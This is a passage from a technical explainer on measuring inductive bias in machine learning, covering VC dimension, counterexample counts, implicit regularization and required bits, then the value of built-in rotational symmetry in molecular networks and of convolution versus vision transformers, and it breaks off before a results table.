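With all 256 rules, the oatmeal learner can label the eight kinds of bowl in every possible way, so the dimension is 8. With only the eight one-feature rules, the dimension is 3. These rules can label three bowls in all eight possible ways if one bowl is only hot, one is only bright, and one only reeks. "Tasty if hot" picks out the first bowl, "tasty if not hot" picks out the other two, and the rules for the other features do the same for the other bowls. "Always tasty" and "never tasty" give the remaining two labellings. Four bowls can be labelled in 16 ways, which is too many for eight rules. The two measures agree here, since the restriction also reduces the total from 8 bits to 3.

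Haussler applied the dimension to what he called the effective hypothesis space, the hypotheses that a learner might choose for a given kind of target and number of examples. The dimension can then measure some soft biases too. With 1,000 attributes, the dimension of all conjunctions is at most 2,000. But a learner that always picks the shortest conjunction that fits will never pick one with more than two conditions if the true rule has two. The dimension of its effective space is then at most about 64, by Haussler's formula. The drawback is that the measured strength of the bias depends on the target, because the same learner has a larger effective space when the true rule is longer.

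These measures reveal little about large neural networks, which have hardly any bias by this standard. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions, and that a guarantee based on the size of the hypothesis space doesn't apply to a class that large.

### Counting counterexamples

For a soft bias, Turney proposed counting the training examples needed to overcome it. Warstadt and colleagues did this by replacing a small share of their ambiguous training sentences with counterexamples, which fit the grammatical rule and contradict the superficial one. They tried shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 per cent, or 10, 30 and 100 sentences in 10,000. The switch from the superficial rule to the grammatical one was fairly sudden:

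| Words of earlier training | Counterexamples per 10,000 at the switch |
|---|---|
| 1 million | switch not complete at 100 |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | already partway through at 0 |

These figures combine all 20 tasks, and results for a single task can differ. In one task, the two possible rules were about irregular past-tense verbs and capital letters. RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples to adopt the verb rule. The models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to generalise reliably by that rule, and the smallest models never adopted it.

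This method can compare models that look the same on a fully ambiguous test. If two models follow the superficial rule there, but one stops following it after 20 counterexamples and the other after 80, the second has the stronger bias toward that rule.

It is tempting to convert such a count into a prior probability. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers rule A to be R times as probable as rule B, and assumes that a fraction η of the labels are wrong. Sentences on which the rules agree don't affect this ratio. Each sentence that fits B and contradicts A multiplies the odds of B by (1 − η)/η, so B overtakes A once the number of counterexamples exceeds

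ln R / ln((1 − η)/η)

If A starts out a million times as probable, this takes four counterexamples when the learner assumes that 1 per cent of labels are wrong, seven at 10 per cent, and 35 at 40 per cent. The count therefore depends on both the learner's preference between the rules and how much it trusts the labels.

The conversion is even less reliable for a neural network. If the smallest RoBERTa models were Bayesian learners that assumed 1 per cent of labels were wrong, they would need prior odds of about 10²⁰⁰ to one in favour of the superficial rule to keep it after 100 counterexamples. More plausibly, a network can learn some of the counterexamples as individual exceptions and keep the superficial rule for everything else. Warstadt and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results don't show whether a network responds to the number of counterexamples or to their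 share of the training set.

The count also differs from the number of pseudo-observations, which measures how much weight a prior guess gets in an average, not when a learner switches rules.

### Estimating a hidden penalty

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate the direction and strength of a bias together by expressing it as a penalty. Many training techniques act like a penalty that nobody added on purpose. For example, stopping a network's training early usually leaves it with smaller weights, much as weight decay would.

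Suppose a model has a single weight w and loss (w − 3)², and training starts at w = 0 and stops early at w = 2.4. For a ridge penalty λw² to give the same weight, the slopes of the loss and the penalty must cancel at 2.4. The slope of the loss there is 2 × (2.4 − 3) = −1.2, and the slope of the penalty is 2λ × 2.4 = 4.8λ. This gives λ = 0.25, so stopping early here has the same effect as a ridge penalty of strength 0.25.

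With one weight, some λ always fits a result between 0 and 3. A network with thousands of weights gives one equation per weight, and a single λ can't satisfy them all unless the bias resembles this penalty. The quality of the fit therefore tests whether the assumed direction is right, and λ measures the bias's strength in that direction.

Rudoler and colleagues trained networks with known penalties and recovered the penalties fairly accurately at intermediate strengths. Very weak penalties had too little detectable effect, and very strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that two kinds of penalty were hard to distinguish. They then tested a theory of early stopping in linear regression that predicts a separate penalty for each direction in the data, with each penalty weakening as training continues. With ten weights, the full penalty has 55 coefficients, but one training run gives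 only ten equations, so they combined runs on ten different datasets and recovered the predicted penalty.

The method worked less well with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. A single ridge coefficient measures only the part of dropout's effect that resembles a ridge penalty, and it explained only a small part of the leftover slope in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When Rudoler and colleagues replaced dropout with the estimated penalty, the networks performed differently on new digits.

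### The bits that a task requires

One can also measure how much inductive bias a task requires. In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) define this as

required bits = −log₂ (share of well-generalising hypotheses among those that fit the training data)

After the oatmeal learner has tasted five of the eight kinds of bowl, eight functions still fit. Only one of them is right about every bowl, so the share that generalises well is 1 in 8 and the task requires 3 bits of bias. After only three bowls, 32 functions fit and the task requires 5 bits. Each bowl tasted provides one bit, and the bias has to provide the rest. The result also depends on what counts as generalising well. If one mistake is acceptable after five bowls, three more functions qualify, so the share rises to 4 in 8 and the task requires only 1 bit.

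Restricting the learner to one-feature rules gives it 5 bits of bias by Rendell's measure. If the true rule is "tasty if hot", this is exactly the bias the task requires after three bowls. If the true rule is the more complicated one, the restriction excludes the only function that would meet the requirement.

Listing every function that fits a set of photographs is impossible, so Boopathy and colleagues (2023) calculate an approximate upper bound on the bits required. They treat each class of images as a sphere and estimate its number of dimensions from the data. They consider all functions on these spheres that don't vary faster than a certain limit. Such a function is a weighted sum of waves, and the number of possible waves grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each training example fixes only a few of the weights. The required bits are roughly the number of weights still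 free, multiplied by the logarithm of how precisely each has to be set. If ten weights were free and each had to be within a tenth of its range, that would be 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits.

This calculation gives about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet and about 10¹⁴⁵ bits for Omniglot, where a learner has to recognise handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. Omniglot's figure is higher, even though its characters look much simpler than photographs, because the learner has to turn any set of 20 example characters into a classifier. The learner's input therefore has far more dimensions than a single photograph.

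These totals are much larger than the number of bits in any practical network. A billion weights stored at 32 bits each take up 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the large totals to the enormous hypothesis space, and say they designed the measure to capture general trends, not to be precise. The results are more useful for ranking tasks than for estimating how much information a network has to hold.

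They also used the measure to compare models on ImageNet. A linear classifier provided 2.06 × 10⁴¹ bits, the convolutional network ResNet-50 provided 2.36 × 10⁴¹, and a large vision transformer provided 2.46 × 10⁴¹. They calculated these figures by putting each model's error on new images into the formula for the task. A more accurate model therefore always gets more bits, so the figure expresses accuracy on another scale and can't show how tightly a model restricts its choice. The transformer, for example, gets more bits than the convolutional network, although its architecture arguably imposes weaker constraints.

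### Estimating the bits by sampling

A year later, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bound with a direct estimate. They draw many hypotheses that fit the training data, at least approximately, and measure the error of each on new cases. Hardly any of these hypotheses will have an error below the target, so the researchers fit a curve to the distribution of errors and use it to estimate the probability of an error that low. The negative logarithm of that probability is the required number of bits.

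They did this with two hypothesis spaces. One contains smooth functions built from a Gaussian kernel, which tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The other contains neural networks with nine layers, trained from different random starting points. These are the results in bits, with the earlier bounds for comparison:

| Task | 2023 upper bound | Kernel functions | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
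| Balancing a pendulum | 4.41 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The pendulum and Omniglot tasks differed slightly between the two years, but not enough to explain such large differences in the results. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the differences to the more precise method and to a possibly narrower hypothesis space.

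A requirement of 1 bit means that half of the trained networks can balance the pendulum well enough. For MNIST, about one network in 200 billion would reach the target error, and for CIFAR-10 fewer than one in 10⁹⁸. Nobody could check this by training that many networks, so the estimate relies on the fitted curve having the right shape far from any sampled network. Boopathy and colleagues proved that the error due to limited sampling shrinks as they draw more hypotheses. Drawing more doesn't reduce the error from a curve with the wrong shape, which is a separate term in the theorem.

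The choice of hypothesis space changes the estimate of inductive bias for CIFAR-10 by more than 2,300 bits. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that using neural networks at all provides far more inductive bias than choosing one architecture over another. Using neural networks reduces the estimate by a much smaller proportion for Omniglot, because an ordinary network has no built-in assumption that the answer depends on comparing a new character with the examples.

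When neural networks are the reference, many models contribute 0 bits. LeNet-5, a convolutional network, scores 0 on handwritten digits because random networks from the reference space did better. On photographs of house numbers, a fully connected network scores 0, the convolutional network AlexNet scores 67.5, and DenseNet scores 507.1. A model can therefore have a bias and still score 0 if that bias adds nothing useful to what the reference networks already have.

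### Comparing the measures

The measures of strength have different units and require different choices in advance:

| Measure | Unit | What it describes | What one has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendell's count | bits | how much a restriction excludes | the space before the restriction |
| VC dimension | cases | how freely a learner can label data | which hypotheses the learner might use |
| Counterexamples | training examples | how firmly a learner prefers one rule to another | the two rules and the training settings |
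| Hidden penalty | penalty coefficient | how strongly training favours certain weights | the form of the penalty |
| Boopathy's measure | bits | how much bias a task requires | the hypothesis space and the target error |

The same network can look weakly biased on one measure and strongly biased on another. RoBERTa's bias is very weak when measured by the number of hypotheses it can represent. It can represent both the grammatical and the superficial rules, as the control tests confirmed for most features. But the version trained on a million words did not fully switch to the grammatical rules even with 100 counterexamples. Counting hypotheses can't distinguish this version from one trained on far more text, because more training doesn't change which functions an architecture can represent.

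Counting hypotheses misses this because it treats all functions in the space alike. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Settings picked at random until they fit the data are therefore more likely to compute such a function. In 1995, Gordon and desJardins made a related distinction between representational bias, which defines the hypothesis space, and procedural bias, which determines the order in which a learner searches it. A count of hypotheses measures only representational bias.

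The units are also hard to convert into one another. Rendell's and Boopathy's measures both use bits, but Rendell's describes a restriction and Boopathy's describes what a task requires. They can be compared directly only if the restriction keeps the target function and both measures start from the same hypothesis space. A difference of 300 bits between two tasks also means little if one figure comes from kernel functions and the other from neural networks. Measures of how simple a network's functions are have a similar problem, because those that are easier to apply usually compare models on different tasks, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025).

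*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) proposes a single number for how badly a learner's bias fits a task. It treats training as data compression and derives a term for the mismatch. The proposal is mainly theoretical so far, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how the term relates to earlier findings about bias and the need for data.

Counting counterexamples is probably the most useful approach for someone who suspects that a model has learned the wrong rule, because the count shows roughly how much corrective data to collect. The test should compare the two rules they care about under the training settings they plan to use. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" without any counterexamples, but needed ten to stop relying on capital letters.

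## Does building in a symmetry still pay when data and compute are plentiful?

A hard bias is safe when it excludes only wrong answers, and some physical symmetries provide such a bias. If someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network restricted to functions with this property can still represent the target function, which has the property too. Such a network should need fewer examples, and with small datasets it often does. But an unrestricted network can learn the symmetry from data, and with tens of millions of training molecules, it is less clear that building the symmetry in still helps.

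### Building a symmetry in, or teaching it

A function f is equivariant under a rotation g if

f(gx) = g f(x)

so rotating the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then rotating the output. The forces on a molecule's atoms are equivariant. Its energy is invariant, which is the special case where the output doesn't change at all.

Suppose an atom has one neighbour, one unit to its east, which pulls it with a force of 2. An ordinary network receives the neighbour's position as (1, 0) and has to learn to output the force (2, 0). After a quarter turn, the position is (0, 1) and the correct force is (0, 2), but nothing in the network's design connects the two cases. A simple equivariant network calculates the distance to the neighbour, which is 1 in both cases. A learned function converts this distance into a number, here 2, and the network multiplies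 the neighbour's position by it, giving (2, 0) before the turn and (0, 2) after it. With several neighbours, the network adds the resulting vectors. Rotating the molecule therefore rotates the predicted forces in the same way, whatever function the network learns.

A small example shows how to measure the strength of such a bias. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to label the twelve hours on a clock face yes or no. If a quarter turn must leave the labels unchanged, 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock share one label. The other eight hours form two more groups of four, so only 2³ = 8 labellings remain. The restriction contributes 9 bits by Rendell's measure, and the learner needs three labels, one from each group, instead of 12.

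Theorists predict much the same for richer problems: a symmetry of n transformations should cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about n. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on a flat pattern of n identical petals, with n between 1 and 12. A saving proportional to n would have a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, but the more conservative of two confidence intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so the exact rate remains very uncertain.

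The alternative to building in a symmetry is data augmentation, or transforming the training examples at random. For a molecule, this means rotating it by a random angle, rotating the recorded forces to match, and leaving the energy unchanged. The network can still represent functions that break the symmetry, but the training data don't favor them.

How well this works depends on how many transformed copies the network has to see. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, make a rough estimate by assuming that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångströms, about a tenth of the width of a small atom. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can rotate to anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms. Dividing that into patches of 0.1 by 0.1 gives about 20,000 rotations. Their estimates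 for other symmetries are very different:

| Symmetry | Transformed copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reflection through a point) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifting a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering a list of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

Modern networks for molecules almost always build in the fact that the order of the atoms doesn't matter. The dispute is mainly about whether to build in rotational symmetry too, since a network can learn it with extra data or compute.

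One can also make a trained network more symmetric by giving it several rotated copies of an input, rotating its answers back and averaging them. In Adly's experiment, augmentation alone never reached the target accuracy in cases where the equivariant network did, but the augmented network matched the equivariant one exactly when its answers were averaged over all n rotations at test time. The match is not very surprising, because Adly's equivariant network was itself an ordinary network averaged over the n rotations. A molecule can rotate in infinitely many ways, so an average over its rotations can only be approximate.

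### Colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one chosen for its similarity to the standard design. Each network received two successive snapshots of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, and had to predict the position of every corner of every object at the next step. A physics simulator supplied 400,000 such scenes of 96 steps each.

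One set of experiments fixed training compute at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant transformer did far better than the standard one. Augmentation closed this gap, provided that training repeated the same data thousands of times with new random transformations each time.

They then gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. In both cases the error fell as a power of compute:

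error = F / C^γ

where C is the number of operations, F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. The exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping confidence intervals. At every budget, the equivariant transformer had about half the error. The standard transformer needs about 13 times the compute to halve its error, since 2^(1/0.268) is 13, so the symmetry was worth roughly that much compute.

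The advantage of building in the symmetry showed no clear sign of disappearing. The two fitted curves cross at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study, but their exponents are too uncertain to say whether the standard transformer would ever catch up.

The advantage in actual training time was probably smaller. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Their equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so it may have lost much of its 13-fold advantage, though they point out that better software could change this. Both transformers also shared other biases: they ignored the order in which the surfaces were listed, and they moved each object as a rigid whole. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one correct bias to a network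 that already has others.

### Four networks and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in a symmetry grows with compute. They trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million molecules and showing each one to the network once. All the networks use message passing, in which the network keeps a list of numbers for each atom and repeatedly updates it with information from nearby atoms. The networks differ in how they handle geometry.

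The unconstrained network, MPNN, receives the raw arrows from one atom to another. MC-EGNN uses distances and arrows, much like the simple example above. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms at a time, which don't change under rotation. eSEN also keeps higher-order features. A feature of order 0 is a plain number, one of order 1 is an arrow, and higher orders describe finer directional patterns, such as a clover leaf.

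If the error is proportional to C^−γ, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−γ, and halving it takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute:

| Network | Built-in rotational symmetry | Exponent γ | Error left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | none | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
| MC-EGNN | yes, with arrows | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | yes, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
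| eSEN | yes, with higher-order features | 0.403 | 40% | 6 times |

Small differences in the exponent lead to large differences in error as compute grows. A thousandfold increase in compute reduces MPNN's error to 37 per cent of its original value and eSEN's to 6 per cent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the networks with higher exponents also improved faster when compared by hours of training on identical hardware, which accounts for how slowly equivariant operations run.

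They also tried to get the same benefit without changing the architecture, by running MPNN on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and adding its errors on them to the training loss. This symmetry penalty slightly improved how fast the error fell with more data, but it left the compute exponent unchanged. Each training step also took six times as much compute. On the fitted curve, that makes the error at a given compute budget about 29 per cent higher, because 6^0.142 is 1.29.

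Augmentation was more useful when data were scarce. With only 1 per cent of the molecules and 100 passes through them, MPNN began to overfit, and its error stopped following the power law. Randomly rotating the molecules restored the power law, with an exponent of about 0.14, as if every pass had used new data. But eSEN also kept its own exponent, so the gap between the two models continued to grow. Averaging MPNN's predictions over several rotations lowered its error by a constant factor but also left the exponent unchanged.

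### What the exponents compare

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should build symmetry in, especially at large scale. Their results support a somewhat different claim, that most of the range in exponents across their four networks comes from how richly a symmetric network describes geometry. Going from no symmetry to the simplest symmetric network only raises the exponent from 0.142 to 0.173, while the three networks that respect rotation exactly range from 0.173 to 0.403.

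GemNet-OC's features have order 0, lower than those of MC-EGNN, but it scales better, probably because each message depends on four atoms instead of two. Within eSEN, raising the highest order from 2 to 4 also improved the scaling exponent, although both versions are exactly symmetric. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh themselves note that symmetry alone is a puzzling explanation for such a large effect. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them.

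This interpretation would also explain why Brehmer and colleagues found no clear difference in exponents. Their two transformers were much more alike, and the symmetric one had a constant advantage. The tasks differed, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A steeper curve also doesn't mean a lower error at every scale. By the fitted curves, GemNet-OC is more accurate than eSEN below about 10¹⁶ operations, and eSEN is more accurate above that. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes a similar pattern for data in recent studies. Augmentation gave better accuracy on small datasets, but networks that first rotate each neighbourhood of atoms into a standard position improved faster with more data. This reverses the usual expectation that built-in biases help most when data is scarce.

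### Systems that left the symmetry out

The best-known system to drop rotational symmetry is AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins, DNA, drugs and other molecules fit together. AlphaFold 2 attached a coordinate frame to each amino acid, whereas AlphaFold 3 works directly with atom positions. It starts from random positions and removes the randomness step by step, and it is trained on molecules in random orientations. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report that the architecture didn't need built-in symmetry under rotations or shifts, and that they left it out to keep the model simple. They had already noticed that removing most of the complexity from the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2 changed its accuracy only modestly.

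AlphaFold 3 predicts protein complexes more accurately than the earlier AlphaFold system for that task. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what built-in symmetry would have contributed. Still, a leading system can do without it, even though the number of known protein structures is small compared with the datasets used to train language models.

*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) challenges the results on molecules more directly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had left out plain transformers because training became unstable as the models grew. Kreiman and colleagues trained one with a billion parameters on the same family of molecular data, giving it only coordinates, atom types and overall properties such as charge. It had no built-in symmetry under rotation and no list of which atoms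 were neighbours. Its accuracy on energies and forces was competitive with that of eSEN when both used the same data and training compute.

The transformer had also learned some physics that designers usually build in by hand. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly as the inverse square of their distance, much as electrical forces do. It dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cutoffs that other networks use to decide which atoms are neighbours. MPNN was probably a poor representative of unconstrained networks, because if its exponent of 0.142 applied to all of them, we would expect this transformer to be far behind eSEN.

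### The 2026 replies

Bigi and colleagues scaled up the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), a network that learns rotational symmetry from data augmentation, and compared it with eSEN, which has the symmetry built in. On the SPICE molecular dataset, PET predicted energies more accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and forces more accurately in five. PET was trained for three times as many passes through the data because it also had to learn the symmetry, but each pass took less compute, and they estimate that the total compute was about the same. On a standard test of finding stable materials, a larger PET scored 0.924 to eSEN's 0.925, and it was better at predicting how crystals vibrate.

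Learned symmetry is approximate, and small violations can matter. At low temperatures, titanium has a highly symmetric arrangement of atoms that is unstable. An exactly equivariant network predicts that the forces in this arrangement cancel, so a simulation that starts there stays there. Small errors in PET's learned symmetry move the atoms slightly, and they then shift into a more stable arrangement. Bigi and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, but it can cause errors in software that relies on the original symmetry. When they let 256,963 crystal structures settle with PET, 70 per cent kept their symmetry by a strict test and 88 per cent by a looser one. Averaging over rotations, or removing the part of the force that breaks a known symmetry, reduces the problem.

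The case for learning the symmetry rests partly on the cost of building it in. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, explain that equivariant networks combine features through operations called tensor products. In the simplest version, the cost grows with the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 costs 64 times as much. Faster versions that use approximations grow with the third power, which makes it 8 times. Designers therefore rarely go beyond order 4, although some properties of a molecule's electrons require order 6 or more. (eSEN avoids part of this cost by rotating each pair of atoms into a standard alignment.)

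Equivariant networks can still reach higher orders by multiplying lower-order features together, but this may fail. In a gold crystal, each atom's neighbours are arranged so evenly that their contributions to the low-order features nearly cancel, leaving little to multiply. Abbott and colleagues trained MACE, an equivariant network, on one slightly disturbed gold crystal and tested it on 99 others. It generalised only for the orders it represented directly. For orders it had to build from products, it fitted the training crystal, but its predictions on new crystals were often no better than predicting zero. The symmetry was a correct bias, but keeping only low-order features to save compute introduced an incorrect one.

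PET has no such cutoff, and the amount of computation in its main layers doesn't depend on the order of the target. As Abbott and colleagues made it larger, its overall error and symmetry violations shrank. It matched or improved on published reference models for several properties and ran faster. A compromise is to find out which parts of a symmetry an unconstrained network fails to learn and build in only those. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, report that this improved both accuracy and stability.

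These three papers come from overlapping teams that develop PET, and they mostly compare finished models that differ in size, training and design. Such comparisons are a good guide to which model to use today, but they can't show whether the gap would widen with more compute, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh claim. To settle that, someone would have to train PET or a plain transformer alongside eSEN on the same molecules, over a wide range of compute budgets, and compare the slopes of their scaling curves.

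The argument matters less where data and models have to stay small. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studies networks that estimate the effect of eddies too small for a fluid simulation's grid. These networks must be fast because they run at every grid point, and their training data come from detailed simulations that take a lot of computation. Among networks that take the surrounding flow into account, the equivariant one made better use of both data and parameters than an ordinary network with augmentation. When the networks saw only a single point, neither equivariance nor augmentation helped, apparently because one point contains too little information.

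### When the symmetry is wrong

Rotating a molecule never changes its energy, but many symmetries hold for only some of the cases a learner meets. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three possibilities for each input and each transformation. Take a network that recognises digits and always gives an image and its upside-down copy the same label:

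| Type of equivariance | Does the transformed input occur in the data? | Does the network's assumption about it hold? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | 0 is still 0 |
| Incorrect | yes | no | 6 becomes 9 |
| Extrinsic | no | there is no right answer to compare | an upside-down 4 is not a digit |

Incorrect equivariance puts a floor under the error. The network has to give one answer to all the transformed versions of an input, so the best it can do is to choose the most common right answer among them. It then gets all the others wrong:

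lowest possible error = sum over groups of (probability of the group − probability of its most common answer)

where each group contains an input and its transformed versions. If all ten digits are equally common and a 6 is exactly an upside-down 9, the two together make up 20 per cent of the images. The network can get only half of these right, so at least 10 per cent of its answers are wrong. If 6s made up 15 per cent of the images and 9s only 5 per cent, it could always answer 6, and the floor would be 5 per cent.

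When the answer is a number, a network that must give the same answer for every transformed copy of an input does best to predict the average of the right answers over the group. The lowest squared error it can reach is the variance around that average. If the right answer is 2 for an image and 6 for its upside-down copy, and both are equally common, the network does best to answer 4 each time, with a squared error of 4.

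Wang and colleagues tested the digit example with a network that ignores quarter turns and mirror reflections. It classified 92.5 per cent of printed digits correctly, compared with 96.6 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. Nearly all the lost accuracy was on 6s and 9s, falling from about 95 to 63 per cent for 6s and from 96 to 76 per cent for 9s. The network still beat the 90 per cent that the theory allows, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6, so the network can sometimes tell them apart.

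On handwritten digits, the symmetric network got 96.2 per cent right and the ordinary one 98.2 per cent. Accuracy on 6s and 9s fell less here, presumably because people write them differently, but accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6 to 91.8 per cent. A mirror reflection can make a handwritten 2 look like a 5. Someone who had considered only half-turns would have missed this, and it is easy to build in more symmetry than intended.

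They also trained a robot controller that treats left and right as mirror images. This symmetry holds when the task is to stack one object on another, but fails when the task is to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. If c is the share of stacking tasks, the success rate can in theory be at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the controller's results were close to that limit. An ordinary network did about equally well for every mix of tasks.

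Building in the wrong symmetry can be worse than building in none. Adly also built a network with the wrong angle of rotation for the petal pattern, so that it averaged over the same number of points but in the wrong places. This network had the same architecture and number of parameters as the correct version, and differed only in how well it matched the pattern. It needed more data than a network with no constraint. Adly describes the study as exploratory, and it used very small networks, but this was its clearest result.

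Augmentation with a wrong symmetry can cause errors that are as hard to remove with more data as those from a hard bias. If someone turns half of the training digits upside down and keeps their labels, images that look like a 6 will carry the label 6 about half the time and 9 the other half. Collecting more digits doesn't help, because they go through the same process. The network can represent the right rule, but the altered data no longer favour it. Including enough additional unaltered examples can correct this by making the right label more common.

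### Symmetries that lead outside the data

Extrinsic equivariance causes no direct contradiction, since the transformed inputs never occur, but it can still change what the network learns about the inputs that do occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to predict which of eight angles three coloured ducks had turned through between two pictures. If the camera looks straight down, rotating both pictures doesn't change the answer. If the camera is slanted, rotating the pictures produces images it could never take, so the symmetry is extrinsic.

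The equivariant network nevertheless did better than an ordinary one on the slanted pictures, especially with few training examples. Adding rotated pictures to the ordinary network's training data made it do almost as well. The built-in symmetry (rotating the picture) was apparently close enough to the real one (rotating the ducks) to help.

The same study also tested a version of the task in which the symmetry was incorrect. Whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, the correct answer was the angle measured in the opposite direction. Reversing the direction makes no difference for two of the eight angles, 0 and 180 degrees. For the other six, an equivariant network can be right only half the time, which limits its accuracy to 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5 per cent. Its results matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better. Adding rotated pictures to the training data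 made the ordinary network less accurate.

Extrinsic equivariance can also hurt by hiding a feature that would have made the task easy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two classes of points form interlocking spirals, one higher than the other. An ordinary network can separate them with a flat horizontal surface, but a network that treats up and down as equivalent has to trace the winding boundary between the spirals, which is much harder to learn.

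The same effect appeared with the robot. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the table were different shades of grey, so mirrored scenes never occurred. The symmetric controller could in principle use the shades to tell left from right, but it had to learn which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5 per cent of trials, compared with 99.5 per cent for the ordinary network, which could tell left from right directly. The bias made the correct solution hard to find even though it was within the hypothesis space.

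## When does a less constrained model overtake a more constrained one?

A less constrained model overtakes a more constrained one once it has learned from data what the constraint provided, as long as the constraint also rules out something worth learning. When this happens depends on the amount of distinct data, how often training repeats it, the available compute, and how strongly the training procedure discourages memorising. Two well-known comparisons seem to conflict. In image recognition, the less constrained model overtook the other when data were plentiful, but in language modelling it did so when data were scarce.

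### What moves a crossover

Suppose that with n million training images, two models have these errors, in per cent (the numbers are invented):

constrained model: 10 + 5/n

flexible model: 8 + 25/n

The first term in each line is the approximation error, and the second is the estimation error. With 1 million images, the constrained model has a total error of 15 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the flexible model. The curves cross at 10 million images, and with 100 million the flexible model's error is almost two percentage points lower.

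Changes to either model can move the crossing point. If better training lowers the flexible model's 25 to 9, the curves cross at 2 million images. If a better design lowers the constrained model's floor from 10 to 8.5, they cross at 40 million, and if it lowers the floor to 8, they never cross. Real errors fall at varying rates, as the scaling exponents of the molecular networks showed, but a crossover between two real models still depends on how well each was designed and trained, as well as on the constraint that separates them.

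### What a convolution assumes

Suppose a photograph is divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, with one number describing each patch. A layer that calculates a new number for every patch from all the old ones needs 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights. A convolution needs fewer weights because it makes two assumptions. The first is locality, which means that each new number depends only on a small neighbourhood, say 3 by 3 patches. This leaves at most 1,764 weights. The second is weight sharing, which means that the layer uses the same nine weights everywhere. A network that has learned to detect an ear in the top left corner can therefore detect one in the bottom right.

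*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which gives up most of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images. It still applies some calculations to each image patch separately with shared weights, but its attention layers aren't limited to neighbouring patches. It also learns a position label for each patch, and these labels initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours. If someone shuffled the patches of every photograph in the same way, a vision transformer could learn just as well, whereas a convolutional network would lose most of the benefit of locality.

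The transformer has to learn this layout from data, and it does. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position labels, as did patches in the same row or column. In the early layers, some attention heads used only nearby patches, much like convolutions, while others used patches from across most of the image.

### The 2020 result

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on three collections of labelled photographs and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. These are the percentages of ImageNet test images that two sizes of the model classified correctly:

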